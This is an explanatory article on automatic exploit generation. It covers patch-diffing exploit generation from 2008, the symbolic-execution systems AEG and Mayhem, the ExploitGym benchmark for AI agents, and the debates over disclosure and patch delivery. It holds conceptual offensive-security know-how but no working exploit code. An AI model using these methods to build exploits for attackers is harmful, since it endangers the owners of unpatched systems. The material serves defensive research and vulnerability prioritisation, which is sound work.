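# Automatic exploit generation and the use of machine learning to speed it up

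## What an exploit is and why defenders write them

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Attackers use exploits to break into systems, and defenders use them to decide which flaws to repair first. People have written exploits by hand for decades. Automatic exploit generation (AEG) uses a computer program to produce working exploits with little or no human help. Researchers began to automate parts of the work in the 2000s with methods from mathematical logic, and by 2026 language models could build exploits for a fair number of known flaws in real software.

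### Basic terms

Suppose a photo viewer opens whenever someone clicks on a picture attached to an email, and it displays the picture's caption. The programmer set aside memory for a caption of 100 characters but forgot to make the program check a caption's length before copying it in.

The missing check is a bug, a mistake in the code. Bugs are common, and many have nothing to do with security. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 per 1,000 lines of code before thorough review. A bug is a vulnerability only if someone could use it to break the software's security. Here, that depends on whether an overlong caption spills into memory that the viewer uses to decide what to do next. Reading the source code is not always enough to tell. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an article in the magazine *Communications of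 the ACM* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014), describes a program that writes 12 bytes into a space of 11. This is a bug, but most compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run) add a little padding after the space, so the extra byte probably does no harm.

Now suppose someone sends a picture with a caption of 5,000 characters and the viewer crashes. That picture is a trigger input. It exposes the flaw, but the sender has only closed a window on another person's screen. An exploit would be a picture with a caption written so precisely that the viewer keeps running under the sender's control instead of crashing. The payload is the part of the exploit that then does what the sender wanted. A criminal's payload might install spyware, while a researcher's might only open a command window to show that the exploit works. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues,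 2026), a test of how well AI systems write exploits, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack", and most of the difficulty lies in turning the crash into a controlled result.

CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. It adds that the effect may be only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, so writing an exploit need not be a hostile act. Malware, the software that adversaries use to compromise a system, is a separate category, and some of it uses no exploit.

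A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not patched. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has disclosed and patched, but that stays open wherever nobody has installed the patch. N-days last because the maker repairs the photo viewer once, but somebody has to update each computer running it. CERT/CC draws this distinction between a product and its instances. As Ablon and Bogart point out, attackers therefore need zero-days mainly against organisations that keep up with their patches. Against other organisations, attackers can use older vulnerabilities. The time to exploit is the interval between the disclosure of a vulnerability, or of its patch, and its first known use in an attack.

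Mitigations are general defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so the sender of the malicious picture no longer knows where to direct the viewer. Data-execution prevention (DEP) stops a program from running instructions held in memory that it can change, so instructions smuggled in as a caption will not run. Attackers can get round DEP by reusing instructions already in the program, and a second vulnerability may reveal the positions that ASLR hides. Still, an exploit that works with the mitigations off will often just crash the program when they are on.

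### Methods and tools

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of inputs, often random alterations of a valid one, and watching for crashes. It easily produces inputs that trigger bugs, but it doesn't directly show what an attacker could do with them.

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of fixed inputs and collects the conditions that lead down each path through the code. In the photo viewer, the caption's length would be an unknown, *n*, and the path that ends in the overflow would have the condition *n* > 100. A program called a constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions on a path. If researchers add the condition that the sender ends up in control, a solution is an exploit. The AEG systems of 2011 to 2014 were based on this idea.

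A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next, so it can write text and code. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers usually charge by the token, so token counts also measure cost. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, running code and reacting to the results. The loop needs a way to detect success, which a verifier provides by automatically testing whether an exploit achieved its goal.

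### Why defenders want exploits

Software makers usually know of far more bugs than they can fix. In January 2013, the public bug tracker for Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, listed more than 103,000 open bugs, according to a 2014 article by Avgerinos and colleagues. That count excluded entries tagged as trivial or as feature requests. The Firefox browser had 7,597 open bugs and version 3 of the Linux kernel had 1,293. Nobody knew which of these bugs an attacker could exploit, so developers could not be confident about which to fix first.

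On a smaller scale, the team used a simple script to fuzz 1,168 programs from Debian, another version of Linux. After about 13 minutes they had 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. They then ran their exploit generator on the crashes and also checked each bug by hand. Five of the 52 bugs allowed an attacker to take control of the program, and the generator produced working exploits for four of them. A developer with that result can fix those five first and leave the other 47 for later. A larger search of Debian, which the team began in 2013, had found more than 13,000 bugs by the time they wrote, more than 150 of them exploitable. That is a little over 1%, but the real share may be higher, since the generator missed one of the five exploitable bugs in the smaller test.

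An exploit can also settle a dispute over whether a flaw is exploitable. In 2014 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, disclosed a flaw in glibc, a basic library that most Linux programs use. The flaw let a program write a single zero byte just past the end of a block of memory. Many people in the Linux world doubted that anyone could exploit so small an error, particularly since glibc had built-in checks against this kind of corruption. Ormandy's colleague Chris Evans recalled in scarybeastsecurity's *Further hardening glibc malloc* (2017) that "the only thing to do was to write an exploit." His exploit (Evans, 2014) turned an ordinary user of a Linux machine into its administrator. He said he wanted to move the industry away from "quibbling" over exploitability, which takes time that could go into shipping fixes. Writing the exploit also led him to recommend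 several other changes, including a stronger check in glibc itself.

The official severity rating of a vulnerability can also be too low. Ablon and Bogart studied the records of a private group of exploit writers, whom they code-named BUSBY. The public vulnerability database listed one flaw as useful only for denial of service, which means making a program or machine unavailable. BUSBY had been using it to gain higher privileges on the machine, which is usually much more serious. An organisation that prioritised repairs by the public rating would have fixed that flaw late.

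Once the maker has written a patch, it can use the exploit to test it. The exploit should work on the old version and fail on the new one. If it still works on the new one, the maker finds out before the customers do. If it fails, the patch may still be incomplete, because a patch can block one input and let through another that differs slightly. Wang and colleagues add that exploits let defenders check whether a mitigation stops attacks. Exploits can also help people who cannot patch at once. Some security products filter network traffic for known attacks, and Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) noted in *AEG*, the paper on their first complete system, that defenders could derive such filters from automatically generated exploits without waiting for a real attack.

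All of this depends on exploits that work. A failed attempt to write one is poor evidence that a bug is harmless, because the person or program may have missed a way to exploit it. The bug may also become exploitable later. Ablon and Bogart found that exploit writers keep lists of vulnerabilities they cannot yet use and return to them when a new release of the software removes an obstacle. A working exploit shows that a flaw gives control of a program, but not that an outsider can reach that program in a particular office or data centre. The main example in the 2014 article was a program that an attacker would ordinarily have no way to reach, which the team chose so that publishing the exploit would do little damage. A sensible repair list has to take account of both whether a flaw gives control and whether an outsider can reach the program.

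### The dual-use problem

Attackers can also use the picture file that convinces the photo viewer's maker to act. It will work, perhaps with some adjustment, on every computer that still runs the old version. Avgerinos and colleagues presented their research as a tool for defence and acknowledged the offensive uses in the same article. They wrote that governments were building up their capacity for computer warfare and that exploits had become "a new type of ammunition", so anything that made exploits faster and easier to produce could change what a state was able to do.

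Coordinated disclosure is a custom meant to limit the damage from vulnerabilities. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the finder and the product's maker agree on a date and publish together, typically without the proof of concept (sample code that demonstrates the attack), to slow down anyone who wants to copy it. CERT/CC's general principle is to balance defenders' ability to act against any increase in the attacker's advantage. Withholding the proof of concept helps only while other people find it hard to write their own, so it delays attackers very little if a program can produce an exploit from the published patch within hours.

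How much automation helps each side depends partly on how good an exploit that side needs. A defender needs to demonstrate the exploit only once, on a machine they choose, and can turn the mitigations off. An attacker's exploit has to work on someone else's machine with the mitigations on, preferably without repeated crashes that someone might notice. Crude automatic exploits should therefore be more useful to defenders than to attackers, and that advantage should shrink as the tools improve. Defenders also have more to do once the exploit exists, because they must write a patch, test it and install it on every instance, while an attacker needs only one unpatched instance.

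The effect of automation also depends on the attacker. Ablon and Bogart judged in 2017 that any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If so, automation gives well-funded groups more speed and volume but little access that they could not already buy. It would make more difference to people who have the motive but lack the skill, which is the concern Wang and colleagues raise about AI agents. The 2011 paper had already said it was unfounded to assume that untrained attackers would struggle to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. That claim was too strong at the time, because the system needed a program's source code and was not designed to defeat ASLR and DEP, so an untrained attacker could have used it against only a narrow set of targets.

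Governments have a third option, which is to keep an exploit secret. This leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw, so the policy debate centers on how often that happens. In the BUSBY records, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year, and Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survived for 6.9 years on average. Supporters of stockpiling can cite the low rate of rediscovery, while opponents can answer that the rate is above zero and the harm could be severe. The figures also cover only flaws that somebody made public, so they don't measure how many of the same flaws a rival state had found and kept secret.

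### Why the work was slow

According to the 2011 paper, the state of the art in this kind of exploit writing was "for a human to think very hard". This is partly because exploits depend on details that programming languages are designed to hide. To take over the photo viewer, the sender has to know how many bytes separate the caption from the memory that controls the program, what the viewer stores in between, which characters it will refuse to copy, and how the processor carries out each instruction. The first success is rarely enough. Wang and colleagues describe modern exploitation as a series of steps in which the writer starts from an error of a few bytes, uses it to gain the ability to read or change more of the memory, and gets past one mitigation after another before reaching anything of value. A mistake at any stage usually causes a crash.

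Making an exploit reliable takes further work because the writer can seldom test it on the real target, whose software version, language settings and workload may all differ from those in the laboratory. Some of the researchers Ablon and Bogart consulted keep tables of every version and configuration and test the exploit about a thousand times on each.

The BUSBY records give an unusual measure of how long skilled people took to develop exploits. They cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and some of the group's researchers had worked for nation-states. The median time from finding a vulnerability that seemed worth exploiting to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. The fastest took one day and the slowest 955. Writers finished 71 percent within a month, and 10 percent took more than 90 days.

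Ablon and Bogart call this "relatively fast", which is fair for a government planning an operation, but it is far too slow for a maintainer with a long list of bugs. At 22 days each, the 52 bugs that the Debian script found in 13 minutes would keep one expert busy for more than three years. The comparison is rough, because BUSBY wrote exploits fit for delivery to clients and a maintainer needs much less. But the data also understate how long the work took, because the count of days began only after someone had found the vulnerability and judged it promising, and 14 percent of the entries never got beyond a proof of concept. All the records came from one group, and in a few cases the dates rest on its members' memories.

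### Questions to ask of each case

Claims about automatic exploit generation are hard to compare because the conditions vary so much, starting with what each system is given. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different capabilities, and a system that receives an input triggering the flaw doesn't have to find it. The 2011 system received source code and looked for the flaws itself. *ExploitGym* gives its agents the source code, a trigger input and a description of the flaw, but by default withholds the patch, which would reveal the cause.

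How much an exploit proves also depends on which mitigations were on. Evans's 2014 exploit worked against real software, but he chose a 32-bit system, where ASLR is weaker, and later said he had not had to defeat it thoroughly. The exploit showed that the flaw was exploitable, which was his aim, but not how hard the same attack would have been on a 64-bit machine. Wang and colleagues run their tests both with and without standard defences, so readers can see how much of the success depends on those defences being off.

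An exploit generation system also needs a verifier, because neither a crash nor the system's own report of success is enough to show that an exploit works. The 2011 system ran each finished exploit and checked that a command window opened. Wang and colleagues hide a freshly generated secret where an agent can read it only by running code without authorisation. A second agent then reviews how the first one reached the secret, since it may have used a different, easier flaw, which would show nothing about the one under test.

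Exploit generation is often called "automatic" even when people help with it. Someone has to choose the target and get the software to run, and people may also supply hints along the way or pick out the good results from many bad ones. The 2011 system needed little manual work. A person compiled the program in two forms and then typed one command. When an expert steps in each time a system gets stuck, the result reflects what the two can do together more than what the system can do alone.

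Cost in money and time comes last and is the easiest to misread. Ablon and Bogart list expenses that a price per exploit can leave out, including finding the vulnerability, running a test laboratory, and maintaining the exploit as the target software changes. Hours of computing are also a different quantity from the BUSBY median of 22 calendar days. Most importantly, the cost per exploit includes failed attempts. If a system succeeds once in ten tries, the other nine count too, so Wang and colleagues report average cost and time for all attempts as well as for the successful ones.

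## Working backwards from a patch: the 2008 study

A patch shows where a flaw was to anyone who compares the new version of the program with the old one. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated part of turning that comparison into an attack. Their system didn't need source code, a description of the flaw or an input that triggered it. For each of five Microsoft programs, it took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes to produce an input that the old version mishandled.

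Skilled people already built exploits from patches by hand. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post about the study, gives an example from its writer's work on a product that filters out attacks. Researchers had found the flaw behind Blaster, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine), but refused to release details. The writer's team therefore compared Microsoft's patch with the old code, built an exploit from the difference and used it to write a filter. Attackers read patches in the same way. Errata thought somebody would probably have a working exploit for any major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Oh (2009), in *Fight against 1-day exploits*, reported that some researchers claimed to finish analysing a patch in 20 to 30 minutes.

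### The method

Brumley and colleagues started with a program, its patched version and a safety policy, a rule that classifies a running program's behavior as safe or unsafe. They wanted to find an input that makes the original program behave unsafely but that the patched version handles safely. They called any such input an exploit, even if it only crashed the program, and this broad definition caused much of the later argument.

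They concentrated on programs that accept input they should reject. Makers often fix such a program by adding a check. The maker of the photo viewer, for example, might add a test that a caption has no more than 100 characters. The new check shows where the flaw is and the condition for reaching it, since a caption that fails the test would probably overflow the old viewer.

The system first used a free tool to compare the old and new versions of a program and list the checks that appear only in the new one. For each check, the system worked out what an input must look like to reach the check and fail it, then used a constraint solver to find such an input. It then ran that input on the old program to see whether anything unsafe happened.

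The test on the old program is necessary because not every new check repairs a flaw. A reader of Schneier's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (2008), a blog post on the study, imagined a patch that lowers the number of copies a customer may make of a song from four to three. A request for four copies would fail the new check, but it would not exploit the old version. A monitor for unsafe behaviour would reject this false alarm, but it detects only the kinds of harm its makers planned for. The team's monitor detected misuse of memory but not leaked files or endless loops, so the team confirmed two of its five results by hand.

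### A worked example

The paper illustrates the method with a small program modelled on a real flaw in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. The program reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and resizes a block of memory to that many bytes. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps round and starts again from 0. A huge input can therefore leave the program with a tiny block of memory, which it later uses as if the block were large. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the input.

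| Input | Amount added | Sum in 32 bits | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 4,294,967,292 | 2 | 4,294,967,294 | Yes |
| 4,294,967,293 | 3 | 0 | No |
| 4,294,967,294 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 4,294,967,295 | 3 | 2 | No |

Only the last three of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fail. Finding one by random guessing would take 1.4 billion tries on average, or more than two weeks at a thousand tries a second. Real inputs are usually much longer than 32 bits, and guessing soon becomes hopeless as the length grows.

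The system instead starts from the desired outcome, a sum no greater than the input, and works backwards through the instructions that produced the sum. For an even input *x*, *x* + 2 can be no greater than *x* only if the addition wraps, so *x* must be at least 4,294,967,294, which is also the only even number in that range. The same reasoning for odd inputs requires *x* to be at least 4,294,967,293, which leaves that number and 4,294,967,295. Computer scientists call a condition derived this way a weakest precondition. A solver handles one this small almost immediately. For the real Internet Explorer flaw it took 0.17 seconds, once the team had recorded a suitable run of the browser.

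To get a second exploit, the system adds the condition that the answer must differ from the first and solves again. The team found three inputs for the Internet Explorer flaw this way, one already public and two new. A filter that recognises only the public one could miss the others.

### Programs with many paths

The small program has two paths to the check, but real programs can have thousands. The approach that takes the least computation is to record the program handling an ordinary input, such as a harmless web page, and derive conditions along that one path. This failed for a flaw in how Microsoft programs read PNG pictures. PNG files carry a checksum, a number calculated from the contents to reveal damage, and no input that followed the recorded path could both match its checksum and fail the new check. The team also tried covering every path at once, but the solver ran out of memory.

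Combining the two approaches worked. The system followed the recorded run as far as the procedure (a named block of code) that contained the flaw, then considered every path from there. Where it switched mattered a great deal. For a flaw in Windows's handling of IGMP, a protocol for sending data to groups of machines, the route to the flaw passed through five procedures. The last two contained 496 paths, and the solver finished in 23 seconds. Adding a third procedure raised the number to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory again.

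### Results

The times below include comparing the two versions. Where more than one approach worked, they are for the fastest.

| Location of the flaw | Time | What the input did |
|---|---|---|
| Library used by Internet Explorer | 378 seconds | Crashed the browser; gave control after repeated attempts |
| Filter on Microsoft's web server | 28 seconds | Read files in protected folders |
| Windows graphics | 119 seconds | Caused a crash; gave control after repeated attempts |
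| IGMP networking | 186 seconds | Froze the whole machine |
| PNG pictures | 131 seconds | Caused a crash; gave control after repeated attempts |

Comparing the versions often took longer than all the other steps combined. For Internet Explorer, it took 372 of the 378 seconds. The team knew of no public exploit for the web server, IGMP or PNG flaws.

The times leave out new checks that led nowhere, because Brumley and colleagues assumed that an attacker would test all the checks in parallel on many machines. This probably makes little difference here, because when they ranked the checks by how little the surrounding procedure had changed, the right one came first in four cases and third in the other. A more serious limit is that all five flaws suited the method, so the results do not give a success rate for patches in general. If the maker of the photo viewer had made more room for captions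 instead of adding a check, the system would have had no new check to work from.

The claims of control also need care. The team could choose which part of memory an input would overwrite, but the right address changed each time the program started, so they repeated the attack until it worked. In a mailing-list post, *APEG* (2008), Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity quoted their account of this and called it "not true, obviously", without giving reasons. He also asked whether they had sent the IGMP input over a network or fed it directly into the program. Brumley later described the results more modestly in his slides for *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (2011). He listed control as "possible" in the same three cases and added that the earlier work had automatically generated only inputs that violated new checks, "Not control flow hijacks".

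Halvar Flake, who had built a well-known tool for comparing programs, made this criticism within days of the paper's appearance. In *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008), he praised the solver work but refused to call a crash a compromise. He also pointed out that the method worked only on simple flaws. If a patch limits a value that the program calculates indirectly from earlier events, the system may have no way to set that value. Flake was right about the three flaws where taking control required further work, but his statement that the method "does not generate exploits" goes too far. The web server input read files that should have been private, which is all an attacker who wanted those files would need. The IGMP input would be enough to take a machine offline.

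Errata Security thought the study had automated the quickest part of the job. An expert could usually find values that made the changed code misbehave within a couple of minutes. Building a file or network message that reached the code was often the hardest part, and gaining control could take several days. This criticism slightly understates the study's contribution, because the study also took part of the route to the flaw from a recorded run of the program.

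In a 2008 post also titled *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, the security researcher Gunter Ollmann doubted that criminals would pay to build and maintain such a tool, because the experts they would need could already write reliable exploits fast enough by hand. But he also wrote that exploits fetched high prices on the black market within hours of a patch and very little a day or two later. This weakens his argument, since saving even half a day was worth money.

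### The head start

Brumley and colleagues warned mainly about how patches reach users. Microsoft's Windows Update service did not deliver a patch to everyone at once. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) had analysed the service's traffic from about 300 million computers. Each machine checked for updates at random intervals of 18 to 22 hours, and about 80 percent of the internet addresses observed appeared within a day of a release. If the checks are evenly spread, fewer than 1 percent of always-on machines will ask for a patch within ten minutes of its release.

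By then, an attacker who had received the patch early could have an input to trigger any of the five flaws. An earlier worm, Slammer, had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes. The researchers concluded that people who have a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit", and that Microsoft should redesign its update system.

This conclusion assumes that the attacker has a working exploit, and a worm needs one that gives control of the target machine. In 2008, getting from a crash to control usually still took a skilled person. The authors defended their assumption by arguing that defenders should err on the side of overestimating attackers. That is sensible when designing an update system that will last for years, but it does not show that the fully automatic attack was practical at the time.

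### Changing how patches arrive

The researchers suggested three ways to remove the head start and saw problems with each. One was obfuscation, or disguising a patch with so many irrelevant changes that a comparison tool cannot pick out the new check. They expected simple disguises to fail against tools that compare what instructions do instead of how they look, while heavier ones might slow the program down. Flake added that Microsoft would struggle to debug its own disguised code, that users could no longer inspect a patch for a hidden back door, and that nobody would know when attackers had learned to undo the disguise. Errata Security expected an arms race and more bugs in patches that customers already found slow and unreliable, though it thought obfuscation worth considering for a few critical flaws. For Microsoft's products, Oh ruled out heavy obfuscation and proposed lighter changes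 designed to confuse comparison tools.

The study also considered encrypting patches. Microsoft could send out an encrypted patch over a day or so and then broadcast a short key, so that everyone could install it at the same moment. But some machines would be offline when the key went out, and every user would wait longer for the repair, which is dangerous if some attackers already know the flaw. John Bambenek of the Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks attacks, argued in *Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation* (2008) that encryption addressed the wrong delay, because most patches required a restart and people put that off until it suited them. In an earlier post, *The Patch Window is Gone* (2008), he had warned that restrictions on patches would slow down honest users, while attackers could buy a copy of Windows.

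Finally, Brumley and colleagues suggested delivering patches faster by having computers pass them to one another. Flake approved of faster delivery, and Gkantsidis and colleagues had found that such sharing would greatly reduce the load on Microsoft's servers. However, only about 20 percent of machines were always online and able to receive a patch at once, and Brumley and colleagues were unsure that sharing would be fast enough.

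Bambenek preferred patches that need no restart, and temporary workarounds for machines that have to wait. Organisations could distribute the workarounds through a central management system, though an attacker who captured that system would control every machine on it. In *Security Updates and Exploits* (2008), a Microsoft security adviser similarly argued that criminals were getting faster "with or without this kind of technology" and that the industry needed better updates so that customers could install them sooner. About 32 percent of the known 2007 vulnerabilities in the Microsoft products he discussed had public exploit code, so attackers often did not need to work backwards from a patch.

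Many machines are still slow to install updates. According to WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026), Microsoft found that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. Encrypting the download would not protect the rest. The number of repairs has also grown. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, cited a record of roughly 972 vulnerabilities in the September 2026 update and saw it as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Only machines that install the update benefit, though, and each repair reveals a flaw that is still open on the others.

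Open-source projects reveal their repairs even earlier, because developers often put a fix in a public code store before users can install it. Barth, Li and colleagues, including Dawn Song of the 2008 team, studied this problem in the Firefox browser in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011). Firefox's store received an average of 38.6 patches a day, of which only 0.34 fixed vulnerabilities, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made these easier to find by restricting access to its reports on security bugs. An attacker could look up the bug number in a patch's description, find the report locked and conclude that the patch repaired a vulnerability. This method identified a new security patch on 260 of 300 days.

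Mozilla began to disguise the descriptions, so the team trained a standard machine-learning program on what was left, such as a patch's author, size and time of day. An attacker who read the two patches it ranked highest each day would have added 148 days of exposure over 229 days. Even reading two patches a day in random order would have added more than two months. The team did not test how hard it would be to turn the patches into exploits, but noted that source code is easier to work from than the compiled programs of the 2008 study. They recommended that projects show security fixes only to trusted testers until the update is ready, and then publish both together. Fewer people can then review a fix before it ships, a drawback that projects also accept when they embargo news of an unpatched flaw.

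## Exploits as solutions to a formula: AEG and Mayhem, 2011 to 2014

The 2008 system produced inputs that broke a program's rules, but most needed further work before an attacker gained anything. The next systems included both the flaw and the attacker's goal in the formula. Sean Heelan, then a master's student at Oxford, built an early one that took an input that crashed the target, recorded how the target handled it, and used a constraint solver to find changes to the input that would turn the crash into a takeover. In *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* (2009), a blog post announcing his thesis, Heelan described exploits for three common kinds of memory error, including one in a large server application. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), credit him as the first to describe a technique that automatically turns a crashing input into an exploit.

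Someone still had to supply an input that crashed the program. In 2011 Avgerinos and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented a system that searched a program for flaws itself and tried to exploit each one it found.

### Two conditions

They defined an exploit as an input *x* that makes two conditions true at once:

bug(*x*) ∧ exploit(*x*) = true

The sign ∧ means "and". The first condition is true if *x* makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The second is true if *x* also achieves the attacker's stated goal. If that goal is only to crash the program, the second condition can be very simple. The Carnegie Mellon team wanted a command window, so they required that the payload arrive in memory intact and that the program then run it. In the photo viewer, any caption of more than 100 characters meets the first condition,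 but very few of those captions meet the second.

The first condition is not enough, because compiler padding can make a real overflow harmless. In the 2011 paper's example, a program copies 12 bytes into a space of 10, but a modern compiler would typically round the space up to 16 bytes. The copy still breaks the safety rule, but no choice of those 12 bytes would help an attacker.

The 2011 system looked for flaws in a form of the program close to its source, where the search is easier. The source code doesn't show how much padding the compiler will add, so the system then ran the compiled program to learn the real sizes and positions, and used these to write the second condition. If the solver found an input that met both conditions, the system tested it on the compiled program. If not, it went back to searching.

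Computer scientists had long used similar methods to verify software, which means proving that no input can break a given safety rule. *Automatic Exploit Generation* described its approach as verification "with a twist" because it looked for an input that satisfied an exploitability rule. Advances in verification therefore tend to help exploit generators too.

If no input meets both conditions, that rules out only reaching one goal along one path with the techniques built into the system. This doesn't justify treating the bug as non-exploitable, as Avgerinos and colleagues did.

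### Symbolic execution step by step

To write the first condition, the system has to work out which inputs reach each point in the program. *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles, 2012) gives a small example of how symbolic execution finds these inputs. A program reads one byte, *b*, with a value from 0 to 255. It doubles *b*, subtracts 15, and takes one branch if the result is zero and another otherwise.

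An ordinary run uses a particular value of *b* and follows one branch. Symbolic execution leaves *b* unknown and splits into two copies at the branch, each with its own condition:

- first copy: 2*b* − 15 = 0
- second copy: 2*b* − 15 ≠ 0

A constraint solver then checks whether any value of *b* fits each condition. No value fits the first, because doubling always gives an even number and 15 is odd. No input can make the program take that branch, so the system drops the first copy and continues with the second.

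The researcher can test a further possibility at any point by adding a condition. To find out whether the result can be 11, they add 2*b* − 15 = 11, and the solver finds that *b* can be 13. An exploit generator does the same with a much longer formula. Each time the program writes to memory, the generator checks whether the write could land outside the permitted space. If it could, the conditions collected along the path become bug(*x*). The generator then adds the attacker's goal and uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies both.

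The answers depend on how accurately the system describes the program and the machine it runs on. The researchers had to describe what each processor instruction does, and for almost a year they kept finding mistakes in their description of one small family of instructions. The 2011 system also needed models of files, network connections and about 70 services that a program can request from the operating system.

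### Too many paths

Each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion. Researchers call this path explosion. Loops make it worse because they can repeat any number of times. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a loop that copies text one character at a time until it reaches an end marker. With 42 unknown characters, symbolic execution makes 42 copies of the program, one for each possible length, and each copy can split again at later branches.

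Their remedy was a precondition, a condition on the input that the system set before the search began, so that it could ignore any branch that contradicted it. To look for overflows, for example, the system found the largest fixed-size space in the program and considered only inputs at least 10 percent longer. If the largest space in the photo viewer were the one for captions, the system would try only captions of 110 characters or more. Once it fixed the length, the copying loop could run for only one number of rounds, and the 42 copies would become one.

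Avgerinos and colleagues give formulas for the number of copies needed in the worst case. The formulas apply to a program with *N* branches that depend on the input, then a copying loop of up to *S* rounds, then *M* more branches. The first *P* bytes of the input are known in advance. The last column uses *N* = 10, *S* = 100, *M* = 10 and *P* = 8.

| Known in advance | Copies needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
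| Nothing | 2^N × S × 2^M | 104,857,600 |
| Length of the input | 2^N × 2^M | 1,048,576 |
| First *P* bytes | 2^(N−P) × (S−P) × 2^M | 376,832 |
| The whole input | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the length cuts the work by a factor of 100 here, although it hardly reduces the number of possible inputs. It excludes only the value that marks the end of the text, which leaves 255 of the 256 possible values for each byte.

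A precondition may cause the system to miss exploits, unless every exploit meets it. If the system considers only picture files with a valid opening, for instance, it will miss a flaw in how the viewer handles a damaged opening. A precondition that is too strict may exclude every exploit, while one that is too loose leaves almost as many paths to search as before. The team accepted missing some exploits because the full search often failed to finish. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per program, fixing the length almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs the system found.

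Of the remaining paths, the system first tried those on which the programmer had already made a mistake, even a harmless one, because someone who gets a length wrong once may well do so again. In two of the programs the team tested, a harmless bug came shortly before an exploitable one on the same path. The system also followed loops as far as they would go. Many testing tools stop after about three rounds to cover more of the program, but overflowing a 512-byte buffer takes more than 512 rounds of copying.

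### What the 2011 system found

Avgerinos and colleagues tested their system on 14 open-source projects from public lists of vulnerabilities and produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws. KLEE, a general bug-finding tool based on symbolic execution, found only one of the 16 flaws. Its makers designed it to test as much of a program's code as possible, not to look for exploitable flaws. The team had built their system on top of KLEE, so most of the difference must come from what they added.

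The exploits took an average of just under two minutes each to generate on an ordinary dual-core computer. One mail server took more than 21 minutes, which accounts for much of that average. The median was about 17 seconds.

The team called the system fully automatic, and it produced 10 of the 16 exploits with no information beyond the program itself. Four of these needed no precondition, and the other six used an input length that the system worked out on its own. A person had to give a hint for the remaining six exploits. Five of the hints described part of the input, for example that an email address must contain an "@" sign. For the sixth exploit, against a web server, the team supplied the outline of a complete request because the system had got stuck working out where to put spaces and line breaks.

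Fourteen of the 16 exploits were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs or place files on the machine. Both of the new flaws were also local, and the team admitted that most attacks through flaws like these were "not terribly exciting". The results also don't give a success rate for software in general, because the researchers picked programs with published flaws and all 16 flaws were of the two kinds that the system could exploit. The first kind was an overflow on the stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary data. The second was a format-string flaw, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for laying out its output.

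The team also stated that the system always needed source code and that they had not designed its exploits to withstand ASLR or DEP. They said an exploit might fail if the same program was built with a different compiler, but that they could then run the system again on the new version.

### Mayhem and programs without source code

Mayhem, which the same group presented in 2012, analysed compiled programs directly, without source code, so a company could use it to check software it had bought. But a compiled program lacks the named variables and clear structure that make source code easier to analyse, and even a simple task takes far more steps. For one small Linux tool, AEG processed about 11,000 instructions and Mayhem about 395,000. Across several programs, Mayhem was on average 3.4 times slower than AEG.

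Cha and colleagues avoided much of this work by using symbolic execution only on instructions that used the input. In their sample of 24 Linux programs, more than 95 percent of instructions did not use it, and Mayhem ran these at normal speed. This made the analysis about eight times faster.

Mayhem also changed how the system moved between paths. Some earlier tools followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each new one, which repeated a lot of work. Others kept a copy of the program in memory for every unfinished path until they ran out of space. On a small Linux command, the first approach took 1,400 seconds to cover every path and the second took 25. Mayhem used the second approach until memory ran short, then saved compact records of the remaining paths and resumed them later.

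A harder problem arises when the input determines which part of memory a program reads. Suppose the photo viewer converts captions to lower case by looking up each letter in a table. The position in the table depends on the letter, which symbolic execution treats as an unknown. The system could pick one letter and continue, but an exploit may need a different one. Allowing for every position in memory would make the formula too large to solve.

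Mayhem instead worked out the lowest and highest positions the program could read and put only that stretch of memory into the formula. When the team used the simpler approach of picking a single position, they missed 40 percent of the exploits. Mayhem also looked for simple patterns in the memory. For example, the lower-case table has 256 entries, but it adds 32 to each capital letter and leaves everything else alone, so Mayhem could describe it with three straight lines. For one web server, Mayhem at first sent the solver 217,179 queries to work out the ranges. By estimating each range first and reusing earlier answers, the team cut this to 242, and the time to find the flaw fell from about 31 minutes to 77 seconds.

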